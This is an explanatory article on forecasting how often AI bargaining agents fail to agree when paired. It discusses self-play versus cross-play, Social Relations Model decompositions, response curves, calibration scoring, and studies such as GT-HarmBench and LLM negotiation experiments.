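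This is strong evidence that self-play can give a completely wrong picture of cross-play, but only weak evidence that models would match toughness in bargaining. Defecting against a defector in the prisoner's dilemma raises a player's score from 0 to 1, but answering a demand of 60 with another 60 in the demand game earns a player nothing instead of the 40 tokens it could have had. A model that acts to increase its own payoff would therefore retaliate in the prisoner's dilemma and yield in the demand game.

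The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the wording. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos disguised the game and called the two actions Circle and Square, copies of the larger models cooperated in only 36% to 52% of rounds. Even in the original wording, the larger models mostly stopped cooperating with their own copies when they reasoned step by step. A demand game uses numbers instead of the words "cooperate" and "defect", so it may not prompt the same behaviour.

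Another of their games, the battle of the sexes, is closer to dividing a pie. Both players want to choose the same event, but each prefers a different one. In 11 of the 12 ordered pairings, the models settled mostly or entirely on player A's preferred event, whichever model was player A. Player B gave way even though the prompt correctly said that it would get a higher payoff from the other event. Player B therefore seems to have yielded because of its role, not its opponent, although player A's preferred event was also listed first. This is another reason to record an agent's demands separately for each role.

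In Affonso's data, models differ widely in how they react to an opponent's last move. In games of the prisoner's dilemma type, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 5% of the time after its opponent defected. For GPT-5 Nano, the figures were 2% and 1%. Llama 3.3 70B was the only one of the 25 models to cooperate more often after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%). These figures also reflect earlier play and the opponent's strategy, because rounds that follow a defection come disproportionately from games in which cooperation has already broken down or from games against scripts that always defect.

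It is unclear whether models that retaliate in these games also retaliate through their demands. Affonso concludes that cooperativeness and demands are unrelated, because average demands in cross-play fell within the same range regardless of a model's cooperation rate. But Anthropic's models, which include the most cooperative ones, made demands in the lower part of that range, and OpenAI's newest models, which include the least cooperative ones, demanded more. The cross-play figures also exclude the four most cooperative models, which played only against scripts.

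An agent's reaction to its opponent can also depend on how many rounds remain. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth of ten rounds and never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer respond. In a demand game, an agent that insists on 50 to discourage its opponent from demanding more in later rounds has no reason to do so in the final round. Its demands may therefore be higher in early rounds than in late ones, even against the same opponent.

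### Compromise in pairs

A researcher can measure how much a partner changes an agent by testing the agent alone and then with the partner. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) did this with a risk task. Agents chose among nine locations, where higher-numbered locations offered more reward but a greater chance of a predator attack. Each agent made 120 choices alone and then 60 with a partner. Each pair went to the midpoint of its two choices and shared the result equally. All 800 agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, a model from December 2024, with prompts that made them cautious, neutral or bold.

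Partners moved towards each other, as people did in the same task. Alone, cautious agents chose location 3.1 on average and bold ones chose 7.2. Pairs of one cautious and one bold agent averaged 5.7, compared with the 5.1 they would have averaged if neither had changed, because the cautious agents moved further than the bold ones. Among people, the bold partner moved further.

This isn't evidence that AI agents would compromise in a demand game. Moving towards a partner's choice reduces conflict when the two want to be in the same place, but in the demand game, agents reach a deal only if their demands add up to no more than the pie. If one agent demands 60 tokens and the other 40, they have a deal. If the first then lowers its demand by 4 and the second raises its demand by 8, their demands are closer together but add up to 104, so both get nothing. The task also had no equivalent of disagreement,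 since the pair always went somewhere.

The timing of the changes is more useful to a forecaster. People adjusted from trial to trial, closing the gap when they were far from their partner and responding when the partner had just moved towards them. The AI agents closed the gap much more weakly, with a coefficient of −0.08 compared with −0.37 for people, and Okada and colleagues did not detect any response by the agents to the partner's last move. The agents' behaviour looks more like a steady shift towards the partner's general level than a negotiation. If demands behaved the same way, a forecaster would need to know how tough an opponent was on average, but not the order of its demands. However, the personality prompts may have made the agents adjust less than they otherwise would.

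### Models that hardly adjust

Other experiments suggest that many models respond little to their bargaining position. *LLM Rationalis?* tested four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini) in six versions of its house sale. The prompts gave one or both sides a strong or weak alternative to a deal, and more or less time pressure. Any price between $225,000 and $235,000 was acceptable to both sides.

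When the prompt described the house, copies of GPT-4o-mini settled at a median price of $225,000 in all six versions, regardless of how strong the seller's position was. GPT-4.1-mini's median ranged from $230,000 to $233,800 with the description and was $225,000 in every version without it. For GPT-4.1-mini, the seller's leverage therefore changed the median price by at most $3,800, while irrelevant details about the house changed it by at least $5,000.

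Some models did respond to leverage. GPT-4.1-nano conceded less readily when its position was strong. With the house description, o4-mini's median price rose to $235,000 when the buyer was strong and also when the seller was weak, so the seller got the whole gain in the two cases where it should have got less. *LLM Rationalis?* is good evidence that these models handled leverage poorly, but every negotiation was between two copies of the same model, so it did not test how their offers would change against a different kind of bargainer.

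A model can also identify its opponent's priorities correctly and still make poor use of that information. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery and warranty, and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, another 2025 model. In some negotiations the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. In their written reasoning, the informed agents usually identified those priorities correctly and early.

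Knowing the other agent's priorities did not reliably help the agent that had this information. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than with no information. The seller moved towards what the buyer wanted without getting enough in return. Requiring the agents to name a concession and a matching request before each offer did not make the final deals more efficient.

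The sellers that knew the buyer's wishes changed their offers by conceding. An experimenter who recorded a seller's demands without that knowledge would therefore probably overestimate what the same seller would demand with it. Because the sellers were bargaining over several terms at once, this is evidence about concessions in general, not about demands for a share of a fixed sum.

Cosentino and colleagues also found that the final price followed the first price offered much more closely than it followed the agents' priorities. An agent's share may therefore depend on whether its opponent makes the first offer and how extreme that offer is. In the simultaneous demand game, neither side sees an opening offer, so this influence is absent unless earlier rounds or messages supply a number.

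Vaccaro and Curhan expect AI agents to behave more consistently than people. People change their behaviour when an opponent is hostile or when they get tired, whereas an AI agent can stay warm or dominant throughout and begin the next negotiation unaffected by the last. They offer this as an argument for using AI agents in research, not as an experimental result, and it concerns agents with an assigned personality. The larger models that stopped cooperating when they met the 8B model had not been assigned one.

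### Why fixed demands are easier to forecast

If an agent's demands do not depend on its opponent, it can be tested against any opponents, and the results will also apply to opponents created later. If the agent adapts to its opponent, the size of the possible error depends on how often it changes its demand and how much each change matters.

A's chance of disagreement with B ranges from 0 when A demands 40 to 0.7 when A demands 60, so changing one demand can change this chance by at most 0.7. If A makes a different demand in a share s of its games with B, B keeps to its solo distribution, and the two agents do not coordinate, the forecast is wrong by at most 0.7s. In the earlier example of adaptation, A never demanded 40 from B, although it did so in 20% of its other games. The forecast could therefore have been wrong by up to 14 percentage points, and it was wrong by 9.

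Disagreement can be hard to forecast even when one agent always makes the same demand, because the disagreement rate can be very sensitive to small changes in the other agent's demands. Suppose B always demands 45 and A always demands 55. If A raises its demand to 60 in 20% of their games, the disagreement rate goes from zero to 20%. If B's demands were instead spread evenly between 35 and 55, the same change in A would raise the rate by only 5 percentage points.

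Showing that an agent is fixed takes more games than one might expect. Suppose an experimenter runs A 50 times against a tough opponent and 50 times against a soft one, and A demands 60 in about 30% of games. The difference between the two frequencies has a standard error of 9 points, so a real shift of 10 points would probably go unnoticed. The two opponents should also be far apart, since an agent that treats two moderate opponents alike may still react to an extreme one.

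An agent that ignores its opponent may still react strongly to the prompt. GPT-4.1-mini barely responded to leverage, but a description of the house changed its prices by up to 88% of the range in which a deal was possible. A forecast for such an agent is more likely to fail because the prompt changed than because the opponent did.

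## Forecasts that include the counterpart's effect

When agents adjust to their opponents, a forecast needs to include how much each agent changes the other's demands. Psychologists separate such influences with the Social Relations Model, which Kenny (2021) describes developing with Larry La Voie in the late 1970s. They used it for data such as people's opinions of each other, which depend on both the person judging and the person judged. A demand likewise depends on both the agent making it and that agent's opponent.

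### The Social Relations Model

In bargaining terms, the model splits agent i's demand against opponent j into five parts:

demand = m + a_i + b_j + c_ij + error.

The average demand over all pairings is m. The actor effect a_i is how far agent i's average demand is from m. The partner effect b_j is how much more or less than usual agents demand when they face j. The relationship effect c_ij is specific to the pairing of i and j, and the error is variation from game to game.

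Suppose agents F, G and H each play many games against three opponents that always demand 45, 50 and 55 respectively. The table gives the agents' average demands.

| | Opponent demands 45 | Opponent demands 50 | Opponent demands 55 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 59 | 54 | 49 | 54 |
| G | 53 | 50 | 47 | 50 |
| H | 47 | 46 | 45 | 46 |
| Average | 53 | 50 | 47 | 50 |

F demands 54 on average, compared with 50 for all three agents, so its actor effect is +4. The toughest opponent faces an average demand of 47, so its partner effect is −3. Adding both effects to the overall average gives a predicted demand of 50 + 4 − 3 = 51 when F faces that opponent. F actually demands 49, so the relationship effect is −2.

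The experimenter can find an agent's actor effect from its solo distribution, provided the agents under comparison all faced the same panel. To find its partner effect, the experimenter also has to record what the panel demanded from it. Suppose A averages 54 against a live panel and B averages 53. The panel's members demand 1 token less from A than they do from each other, and 3 tokens less from B. A should then demand 51 from B, and B should demand 52 from A, for a total of 103 instead of the 107 given by their averages alone. The experimenter can make this forecast before A and B meet. But the panel must be able to react, because a script that always demands 55 can't show how A and B differ in their effect on a partner's demands.

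Estimating the full relationship effect requires actual games between A and B, and one game is not enough. Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch point out in *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses* (2026) that a single measurement of one variable can't separate the relationship effect from measurement error. If A's demands against B have a standard deviation of 7 tokens, one game could easily produce an apparent relationship effect where none exists. Over 50 independent games, the standard error of A's average demand falls to about 1 token.

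For disagreement, what matters is the two demands together. Their expected total is

2m + (a_A + b_A) + (a_B + b_B) + (c_AB + c_BA).

An agent that demands 6 tokens more than average but causes its opponents to demand 4 tokens less raises the total demand by only 2 tokens. An agent with an average demand can cause more disagreements than this agent if it provokes its opponents into demanding more.

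The model also estimates two correlations between these effects. Kenny calls the correlation between agents' actor and partner effects generalized reciprocity. In bargaining, it is negative if demanding agents usually make others yield. Dyadic reciprocity is the correlation between the two relationship effects in a pair. If it is positive, an agent that demands unusually much from a particular opponent tends to face an unusually high demand in return, and that pair will disagree more often than expected from the agents' averages.

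The model predicts average demands, which are not enough to calculate a disagreement rate. In the earlier example, A and B each demand 40, 50 or 60 tokens, and the independence forecast is 31%. Suppose B's partner effect lowers A's average demand by 3 tokens. If A demands 50 whenever it would have demanded 60, the disagreement rate falls to 16%. If A instead replaces three in five of its 50s with 40s, the rate falls to 25%. If A lowers every demand by 3 tokens, to 37, 47 and 57, the rate stays at 31%.

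When demands are clustered, it is better to apply the model to the frequency of each demand. If the panel's members demand 60 less often from B than from each other, by 10 percentage points, the forecaster can reduce A's frequency of 60s from 30% to 20% and adjust the frequencies of its 40s and 50s in the same way. This still assumes that A reacts to B as the panel did.

### Round-robin experiments with people

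In a round-robin experiment, each member of a group interacts with every other member, so researchers can test whether people bargain consistently or whether their results depend on whom they meet. In a 2008 study, the psychologist Hillary Anger Elfenbein and others had people negotiate with a series of different counterparts. Both the individuals and their particular pairings helped explain how well people performed and how satisfied they were.

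People can't repeat a negotiation as if the first one had never happened, which makes it hard to separate a relationship effect from chance. Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018), in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, got around this by using twins as stand-ins for each other. According to *Twin peeks*, by Washington University in St. Louis, they recruited 124 pairs of twins at a festival in Twinsburg, Ohio. The twins haggled over fictional furniture in two tents, for prizes of $1 to $20. Whenever one twin was negotiating with a counterpart, the other was negotiating with that counterpart's twin in the other tent.

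If both twins do better against the same pair of counterparts than everyone's average results would predict, something about the pairing probably explains it. Elfenbein and colleagues found that pairings explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did. For people's subjective views of the negotiation, individual differences explained more than twice as much of the variation as pairings did.

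Because twins are imperfect substitutes for each other, comparing them may have made the pairing effects look too small. Suppose a pairing effect depends on the product of one trait from each negotiator, and twins have a correlation of 0.7 on each trait. Comparing twins would then detect 70% of the variance due to a single person's trait, but only 49% (0.7 × 0.7) of the variance due to the product. Both twins also met their counterparts in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have produced similar results in the two tents and made the pairing effects look too large, unless the analysis removed the effect of order.

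A result like this does not rule out forecasting from individuals, because a large relationship effect in results can occur without any relationship effect in demands. Suppose one agent always demands 40, another always demands 60, and their opponents are equally likely to demand 40 or 60. The first agent earns 40 against either opponent. The second earns 60 against an opponent that demands 40 and nothing against one that demands 60. The average payoff is 35, the actor effects are ±5, and the partner and relationship effects are both ±15. Relationship effects therefore account for 15²/(5² + 15² + 15²), or 47%, of the variation in payoffs. Yet each agent's demand is the same in every game, and the independence forecast is exactly right.

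The twins study is also weak evidence about disagreement because only 5% of its negotiations ended in stalemate. When two people haggle over a price, a pairing that helps the seller usually hurts the buyer by the same amount. The study therefore shows more about how pairings affect the price than about how they affect the chance of a deal.

Behaviour seems more consistent across partners than results are. In *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners* (Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft, 2023), people in groups of four each negotiated with the other three. The researchers coded a wide range of behaviours and found extensive actor effects and moderate partner effects. They also found that the two people in a negotiation tended to behave alike. The actor effects should help a forecaster, since a demand is a behaviour, but the partner effects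 and reciprocity suggest that a solo distribution will miss an important influence from the counterpart.

*Individual differences in negotiation* (Elfenbein, 2021) argues that people's traits have predicted their results poorly partly because negotiators adjust to each other. They copy some of their counterparts' behaviours and respond to other behaviours with the opposite. They may also choose their counterparts, whereas experiments usually assign them. If tough negotiators seek out people who yield, a forecast based on random pairings will predict too many disagreements, even if it predicts each pair correctly.

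When relationship effects in demands are large, better solo testing can't remove the error they cause. Suppose average demands vary across pairings with a standard deviation of 6 tokens, and half of that variance comes from relationship effects. Even perfect knowledge of every actor and partner effect would leave a typical error of 4.2 tokens in the forecast of each agent's average demand. The typical error in the forecast of the two agents' combined demand would be 6 tokens if the two relationship effects are unrelated, 8.5 if they are always equal, and zero if they always cancel out.

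AI agents are easier to study than people because an experimenter can clear their memory and repeat the same pairing hundreds of times.

### Response curves

A response curve shows an agent's average demand at each level of its opponent's demand. Suppose A demands 56 and B demands 54 against an opponent that asks for an even split. Without any adjustment, their demands would total 110. Now let each agent change its demand by k tokens for every token that the other demands above 50. If A's demand is x and B's is y, the demands settle where

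x = 56 + k(y − 50) and y = 54 + k(x − 50).

Adding the two equations and writing S for the total gives

S = 110 + k(S − 100), so S = 100 + 10/(1 − k).

If each agent lowers its demand by half a token for every extra token the other demands, k is −0.5 and the total is 106.7. If each raises its demand by half a token instead, k is 0.5 and the total is 120.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives x − y = 2/(1 + k). With yielding, A demands 55.3 and B demands 51.3, so the gap grows from 2 tokens to 4. With matching, they demand 60.7 and 59.3. Yielding therefore lowers the total but favours the agent that started out tougher.

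Yielding does not make these average demands compatible either, because the total stays above 105 as long as each agent lowers its demand by less than one token for each extra token the counterpart demands. Yielding can still prevent some disagreements, because actual demands vary around their averages. If the total follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 9.9, as in the earlier examples, the disagreement rate is 84% without adjustment, 75% with yielding and 98% with matching.

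The agents might reach these totals over several rounds by responding to each other's last demand. With yielding, the total goes from 110 to 105, 107.5 and 106.25, approaching 106.7. With matching, it goes from 110 to 115, 117.5 and 118.75. In a single game, the agents would have to anticipate each other's adjustments. If each knows only what the other demands from an even-split opponent and adjusts once to that, the total is 105 with yielding and 115 with matching.

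The two agents need not have the same k, which is the slope of the response curve. If A's slope is k_A and B's is k_B, the total becomes

S = 100 + [6(1 + k_B) + 4(1 + k_A)]/(1 − k_A k_B).

If A yields by half a token and B matches by half, A demands 53.2 and B demands 55.6, for a total of 108.8. B ends up with the higher demand even though it started with the lower one.

Differences in slope can explain some relationship effects. If every agent had the same slope, an agent's demand would be the sum of an actor effect and a partner effect, with no relationship effect. In the table of F, G and H, F lowers its demand by 1 token for each extra token its opponent demands, G by 0.6 and H by 0.2. An experimenter who had tested F only against demands of 45 and 50 could have extended the line to predict, correctly, that F would demand 49 against an opponent that demands 55. The actor and partner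 effects alone predict 51. Games between A and B are therefore most useful for finding what their separate response curves don't predict, such as a reaction to a particular opponent's name.

Real response curves may not be straight, in which case the agents' first demands can determine their long-run demands. Suppose two agents each demand 50 if the other last demanded 50 or less, and 60 otherwise. They will always agree if both start at 50 and never agree if both start at 60. Neither agent's average slope would show that both outcomes are possible.

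### Measuring how an agent responds

The simplest way to measure a response curve is to run the agent against scripts that make different fixed demands, and let the agent see each script's past demands. With 50 independent games against a script that always demands 40 and 50 against one that always demands 60, a standard deviation of 7 tokens gives the slope a standard error of 0.07. Adding scripts at 45, 50 and 55 would help show whether the curve bends.

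The same error in the estimated slopes matters much more for agents that match. If A and B both have a slope of −0.5, it gives the settled total a standard error of 0.3 tokens. If both slopes are 0.5, the standard error is 2 tokens, because each agent's higher demand pushes the other's up further.

For bargaining over several rounds, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011), in *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, proposed testing each agent against two extreme scripts. Hardliner always asks for its best outcome. Conceder Linear starts there too but lowers its demand steadily until the deadline. The agent's concession rate is

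(1 − lowest value demanded)/(1 − value of the opponent's best outcome),

where the values are the agent's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent's lowest demand is worth less to it than the opponent's best outcome, the rate counts as 1. When two agents divide a fixed pie, the opponent's best outcome leaves the agent nothing, so an agent that never asks for less than 60% of the pie has a rate of 0.4.

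Baarslag and colleagues tested 13 strategies, including all seven entrants in a 2010 competition for negotiating programs, on two problems with several issues to settle. They sorted the agents into four types by whether they conceded to each of two opponents, Hardliner and Conceder Linear. Inverters concede only to Hardliner, and Matchers only to Conceder Linear. Conceders concede to both, and Competitors to neither. The table gives an example of each type.

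| Strategy | Concession rate against Conceder Linear | Concession rate against Hardliner | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yushu | 0.11 | 0.95 | Inverter |
| Simple Nice Tit for Tat | 0.42 | 0.01 | Matcher |
| Agent Smith | 0.46 | 1.00 | Conceder |
| Agent K | 0.12 | 0.18 | Competitor |

The four best entrants in the competition all conceded little to Conceder Linear, with rates of 0.20 or less, but their rates against Hardliner ranged from 0.18 to 0.95. A forecaster who had tested them only against a soft opponent would have missed that difference, which matters most when two tough agents meet.

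These types do not always show how an agent responds to its opponent. Boulware, a script that concedes according to the clock and ignores its opponent's offers, has concession rates of 0.14 against Conceder Linear and 1.00 against Hardliner, so Baarslag and colleagues class it as an Inverter. It probably conceded less to Conceder Linear because they reached a deal sooner, whereas Hardliner kept it bargaining until the deadline. Comparing an agent's demands at the same point in each negotiation would avoid this problem. The rates also cover only the offers an agent makes. An agent may accept a share that it would never propose, so two agents with low rates can still reach a deal.

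If an agent's strategy is a piece of code, an experimenter can test how it responds to everything an opponent might do. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini describe strategies in words and then turn them into programs. The models produced 9,216 strategies for three games in which each player chooses between cooperating and defecting, under instructions to favour either the player's own interests or those of the group.

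The researchers recorded each program's choices in games with three opponents. Zero to three opponents could have cooperated in any round, which gives four possibilities per round and 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁶ = 5,461 possible histories over seven rounds, counting the empty history before the first. Because some choices were random, they ran every program 30 times on each history and calculated how often it cooperated.

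They then looked for the main patterns in these rates. The largest accounted for 61% of the variation and broadly tracked how often a strategy cooperated overall, which resembles an actor effect. The second accounted for 9% and tracked how the strategy responded to its opponents' cooperation. Responses could still be important in actual play, because the analysis gave every history equal weight, and 4,096 of the 5,461 histories lead up to the final round. In one of the games, Gemini's self-interested strategies cooperated far more than the other models' in every round but the last, yet their average position on the first pattern was similar. A forecaster should weight each history by how likely the agent is to encounter it.

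Some strategies responded in steps rather than gradually. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, Gemini's group-minded strategies were closest to a rule of cooperating only if all three opponents had just cooperated, while Claude's and GPT's were closest to a rule that required only one opponent to have done so. With such a threshold, a small change in opponents' behaviour can produce a large change in a strategy's response, which a straight response curve would not show.

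The same method would work for demands, but the number of histories grows quickly. With one opponent and demands in multiples of 10, there are 11 possible demands per round and about 1.9 million histories over seven rounds. A program can work through them all, but asking a language model for a demand after each one would be far too expensive. If the agent responds only to its opponent's last demand, 11 tests are enough.

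Willis and colleagues' approach suits agents that will run fixed code. A language model that chooses each demand during the bargaining may not follow the strategy it would have written beforehand. The response curve is most useful when the opponent's code is unavailable, because anyone who has the code for both agents can run the two against each other.

### Correcting the forecasts by testing a few pairs

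An experimenter who has forecasts for every pair can match a few of the pairs to see how far off the forecasts tend to be. A pair's excess disagreement is its observed disagreement rate minus its independence forecast. If the tested pairs disagree, on average, 5 percentage points more often than forecast, adding 5 points to the untested pairs' forecasts is a reasonable first correction.

Testing many pairs briefly gives a more precise estimate of the average excess disagreement than testing a few at length. Suppose the excess varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 8 points, and disagreement rates are around 31%. With 2,400 games in total, testing 24 pairs for 100 games each gives the average excess a standard error of about 1.9 points. Testing six pairs for 400 games each raises it to 3.4 points, because a sample of six is more likely to be unrepresentative.

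The forecast still helps after a pair has been tested. Suppose a pair's corrected forecast is 36% and it disagrees in 52 of 100 games. With the same variation between pairs, the observed rate should get about three-quarters of the weight and the corrected forecast one-quarter, for an estimate of 48%. With only 20 games, the observed rate would get less than half the weight.

With enough overlap between the tested pairs, the experimenter can also estimate a separate correction for each agent. Suppose the excess is 10 points for A and B, 14 for A and C, and 4 for B and C. If each agent adds a fixed amount to the excess of every pair it joins, A adds 10 points, B adds nothing and C adds 4. If a fourth agent, E, has an excess of 3 points with B, then E adds 3. The corrections for the untested pairs are therefore 13 points for A and E, and 7 for C and E. In practice, these estimates would be noisy,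 so the experimenter should move them part of the way towards the overall average.

The pairs tested determine which corrections can be estimated. Kenny describes a block design, in which a group splits in two and each member is paired only with members of the other half. With 16 agents, this takes 64 matchings instead of 120. That is enough to estimate actor and partner effects on demands, but not how much each agent adds to excess disagreement. Adding 5 points to each agent's estimate in one half and subtracting 5 from each in the other would fit the tested pairs equally well, but would change the correction for two agents in the same half by 10 points. Testing a few pairs within each half removes this ambiguity.

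Testing each of 16 agents against three others takes only 24 matchings. A seventeenth agent would then need one solo run and perhaps three matchings, instead of 16. A company should choose the pairs for the overall correction at random. If it tests only the pairs it expects to clash, the average excess will probably be too high for other pairs. It can still run extra games for any pair where a wrong forecast would be expensive, as long as it leaves those games out of the average.

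## Forecasts compared with observed cross-play

Researchers can check an independence forecast by matching the two agents and counting how often they fail to agree. No published study appears to have done this for AI agents' bargaining demands with forecasts fixed in advance. Researchers have either reconstructed games between models that never played each other or matched real pairs without first forecasting how often they would fail to agree.

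### Fixing the forecasts before the matches

In a fair test, the experimenter first records each agent's demands, leaving out any games between two agents whose pairing is in the test, and then fixes a forecast for every pair. The agents then play each other with the same pie, wording, temperature and model versions used when recording the demands. If the experimenter sees the results before fixing the forecasts, they may make choices that favour the forecasts, even unintentionally, such as how to weight the counterpart panel or whether to count an unreadable answer as a failure.

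Suppose A and B, whose forecast disagreement rate is 31% with a standard error of 5.4 points, fail to agree in 40 of 100 new matches. Their excess disagreement is 9 points. The observed rate has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or 4.9 points, so the standard error of the gap is √(5.4² + 4.9²), or 7.3 points. The excess is 1.2 standard errors above zero, and its 95% interval runs from −5 to +23 points, so the forecast could be exactly right or as much as 20 points too low.

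More matches alone would not show whether the 9-point excess is real. Even with unlimited matches, the forecast's own error of 5.4 points would remain, and 9 points is only 1.7 times that. The experimenter needs about 375 recorded demands from each agent and 375 matches to have an 80% chance of detecting a real excess of 9 points.

Testing whether forecasts are wrong on average costs less. With 16 agents that behave roughly like A and B, 50 recorded demands per agent and 20 matches for each of the 120 pairs, the average excess has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so an average excess of 9 points would be easy to detect. Treating the 120 forecasts as independent would give a standard error of 1.1 points, which is too small because each agent's recorded demands are used in 15 of them. The whole test would take 800 solo games and 2,400 matches. At the average price in Affonso's project,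 just under 4 cents a trial, it would cost about $120, so cost does not explain why the test is missing.

Recombining the demands from the matches between A and B isolates the effect of coordination. This comparison is much more precise because an unusual number of demands for 60 would raise both disagreement rates and largely cancel out. With 100 matches, the gap between the rates has a standard error of 2.6 points, so a gap of 9 points would be 3.5 standard errors. It makes sense to report both comparisons.

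In one-shot games between agents that know nothing about each other, a large gap between forecast and observed disagreement would suggest a fault in the experiment, such as a developer updating a model between the solo games and the matches. Matches meaningfully test the forecast only when the agents know whom they are facing, exchange messages or see earlier rounds.

Because people remember earlier rounds, an experiment with human players can compare fixed pairs with random rematching. Players who change partners every round can learn what others in the session usually demand, but they can't take turns with a particular partner or punish one. If fixed pairs disagree in 10% of later rounds and rematched players in 25%, keeping the same partner probably accounts for the difference.

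Recombination should work well for the rematched players if the experimenter keeps each session's data separate. Each session may settle on its own split, and pooling them would then cause the same error as mixing buyers with sellers.

### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasts are well calibrated if pairs with a forecast of about 30% disagree in about 30% of their games, and the same holds at other levels. Sampling error in the forecasts makes even a correct method look slightly miscalibrated. Suppose the pairs' true rates average 31% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each forecast has a standard error of 5.4 points. Pairs with a forecast of 51% will then disagree in only about 46% of games, because sampling error inflated some of their forecasts. An experimenter who overlooked this could interpret the gap as evidence that agents yield to tough opponents.

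Good calibration isn't enough, because giving every pair the average rate is perfectly calibrated and says nothing about which pairs will clash. The experimenter also needs a score that rewards telling pairs apart. The Brier score is the average of (f − y)², where f is the forecast and y is 1 if the pair disagrees and 0 if it reaches a deal. Lower is better. For a pair whose true rate is D, the expected score is

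D(1 − D) + (f − D)².

No forecast can reduce the first term, which comes from luck in individual games. The second term is zero only when f equals D, so forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. Statisticians call such a score proper.

Raw scores make good forecasts look only slightly better than giving every pair the same forecast. If three pairs disagree in 10%, 30% and 50% of games, forecasting 30% for all of them scores 0.210, while perfect forecasts score 0.183. Forecasts that miss by 5, 5 and 10 percentage points score 0.188, which is 81% of the largest possible improvement over 0.210. This percentage is more useful to report than the raw score.

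The average disagreement rate is a strong baseline because it can only be calculated from observed cross-play. Forecasts can rank every pair correctly and still score worse than this baseline. If every pair disagrees 9 percentage points more often than forecast, the error adds 0.09², or 0.0081, to the score. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, predicting the average for every pair adds only 0.08², or 0.0064. In this example, the forecasts would match the true rates if each were raised by the average amount by which the other pairs' rates exceeded their forecasts. The experimenter should therefore score the forecasts both with and without this correction.

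The main alternative to the Brier score uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Two models that demanded 50 in every solo game would get a 0% forecast of disagreement. If they then disagreed even once, the penalty would be infinite, and so would the score for the whole test.

### Cross-play rebuilt from self-play

*GT-HarmBench* contains a large set of reconstructed pairings, though its games offer two options instead of a range of demands. Its 1,535 written scenarios cover risks such as arms races and election manipulation. In each, two decision-makers choose at the same time, and the payoffs follow one of six standard games. Fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 chose an action for both roles in every scenario, so any pairing's result can be found without new games by combining one model's choice in the first role with another's in the second. The models gave about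 46,000 answers in total. Live games for the 210 ordered pairings of different models would have required another 645,000.

The two choices produced the highest total payoff in 63% of self-play games and 57% of reconstructed cross-play games. The change varied by game.

| Game | Best joint outcome | Change from self-play to cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | −13 points |
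| Coordination | Both choose the same option | −8 points |
| Stag hunt | Both take a risk that pays off only if they share it | −7 points |
| Chicken | Both give way (in some scenarios, one is enough) | −1 point |
| Battle of the sexes | Both choose the same option, though each prefers a different one | +6 points |
| No conflict | Both choose the option that suits them both | 0 points |

Coordination in battle of the sexes improved in cross-play because two copies of a model often both insist on their own preferred option. GPT-5.2 coordinated with its copy in 40% of these scenarios and with other models in about 62%. Cross-play can also reduce disagreement in the demand game. Suppose one agent demands 60 in 90% of games and 40 in the rest, while another demands 60 in 10% and 40 in the rest. The first disagrees with its copy in 81% of games and the second in 1%, an average of 41%, but they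 disagree with each other in only 9%.

The more cooperative models' scores fell most in cross-play. Claude 4.5 Opus dropped from 88% in self-play to 67% in cross-play, while Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 35% to 39%. Across the models, the correlation between the self-play score and the change was −0.98. Most of this pattern may be arithmetic. Suppose three models cooperate 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, whoever they face. Both players cooperate in 81%, 25% and 1% of their self-play games, and in an average of 27%, 25% and 7% of their games with the other two models. The most cooperative model loses 54 points and the least cooperative one gains 6, although neither has changed its behaviour.

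A model's quality as a partner also seems to depend little on which model it is paired with. Claude 4.5 Opus was the best partner for 12 of the 15 models, and Grok 4.1 Fast was the worst for 14. This is encouraging for forecasts from individual records, but the reconstruction holds each model's choices fixed, which makes such a pattern likely.

### Why the reconstruction is valid but proves little

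The reconstruction works because each role's prompt describes the situation without saying which model will decide for the other side. The models choose once, without messages or earlier rounds. A live game between Claude and Grok would have used the same two prompts, so neither model could have treated the other differently from a copy of itself.

*GT-HarmBench* also combines the choices scenario by scenario, which avoids the pooling problem. In battle of the sexes, this matters because if a model insisted on its preferred option with the same probability q in both roles and every scenario, two copies would coordinate in 2q(1 − q) of games, or at most 50%. Two copies of Claude 4.5 Opus coordinated in 68%, so something in the stories or the roles must have helped them settle on the same option. A forecast from the model's overall rate of insisting would have missed this. When the researchers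 removed the stories and left only the payoffs, its coordination rate fell to 11%.

The 57% figure is a forecast. The researchers had no observed cross-play to compare it with, so they couldn't use it to test whether independence holds. Running the pairs live would mostly have measured how much the models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. This variation seems modest. When the researchers ran 13 of the models five times on 278 scenarios, on average 92% of a model's self-play results matched its most common result for that scenario.

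The runs for Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro could not be repeated because the developers had withdrawn both models. Reconstruction can still pair a withdrawn model's recorded choices with a newer model's, but nobody can check the result against live play.

In another part of the study, six models read that the other party had promised, or signed a binding contract, to take a particular action. In Chicken, that action was to give way, and many models responded by holding firm. Collisions, in which both sides hold firm, rose from 6% of games to 26% with the promise and 38% with the contract. A forecast based on choices made without these messages would have been 20 to 32 percentage points too low. Something similar could happen in the demand game if each agent hears that the other will ask for only 40 and both respond by demanding 60.

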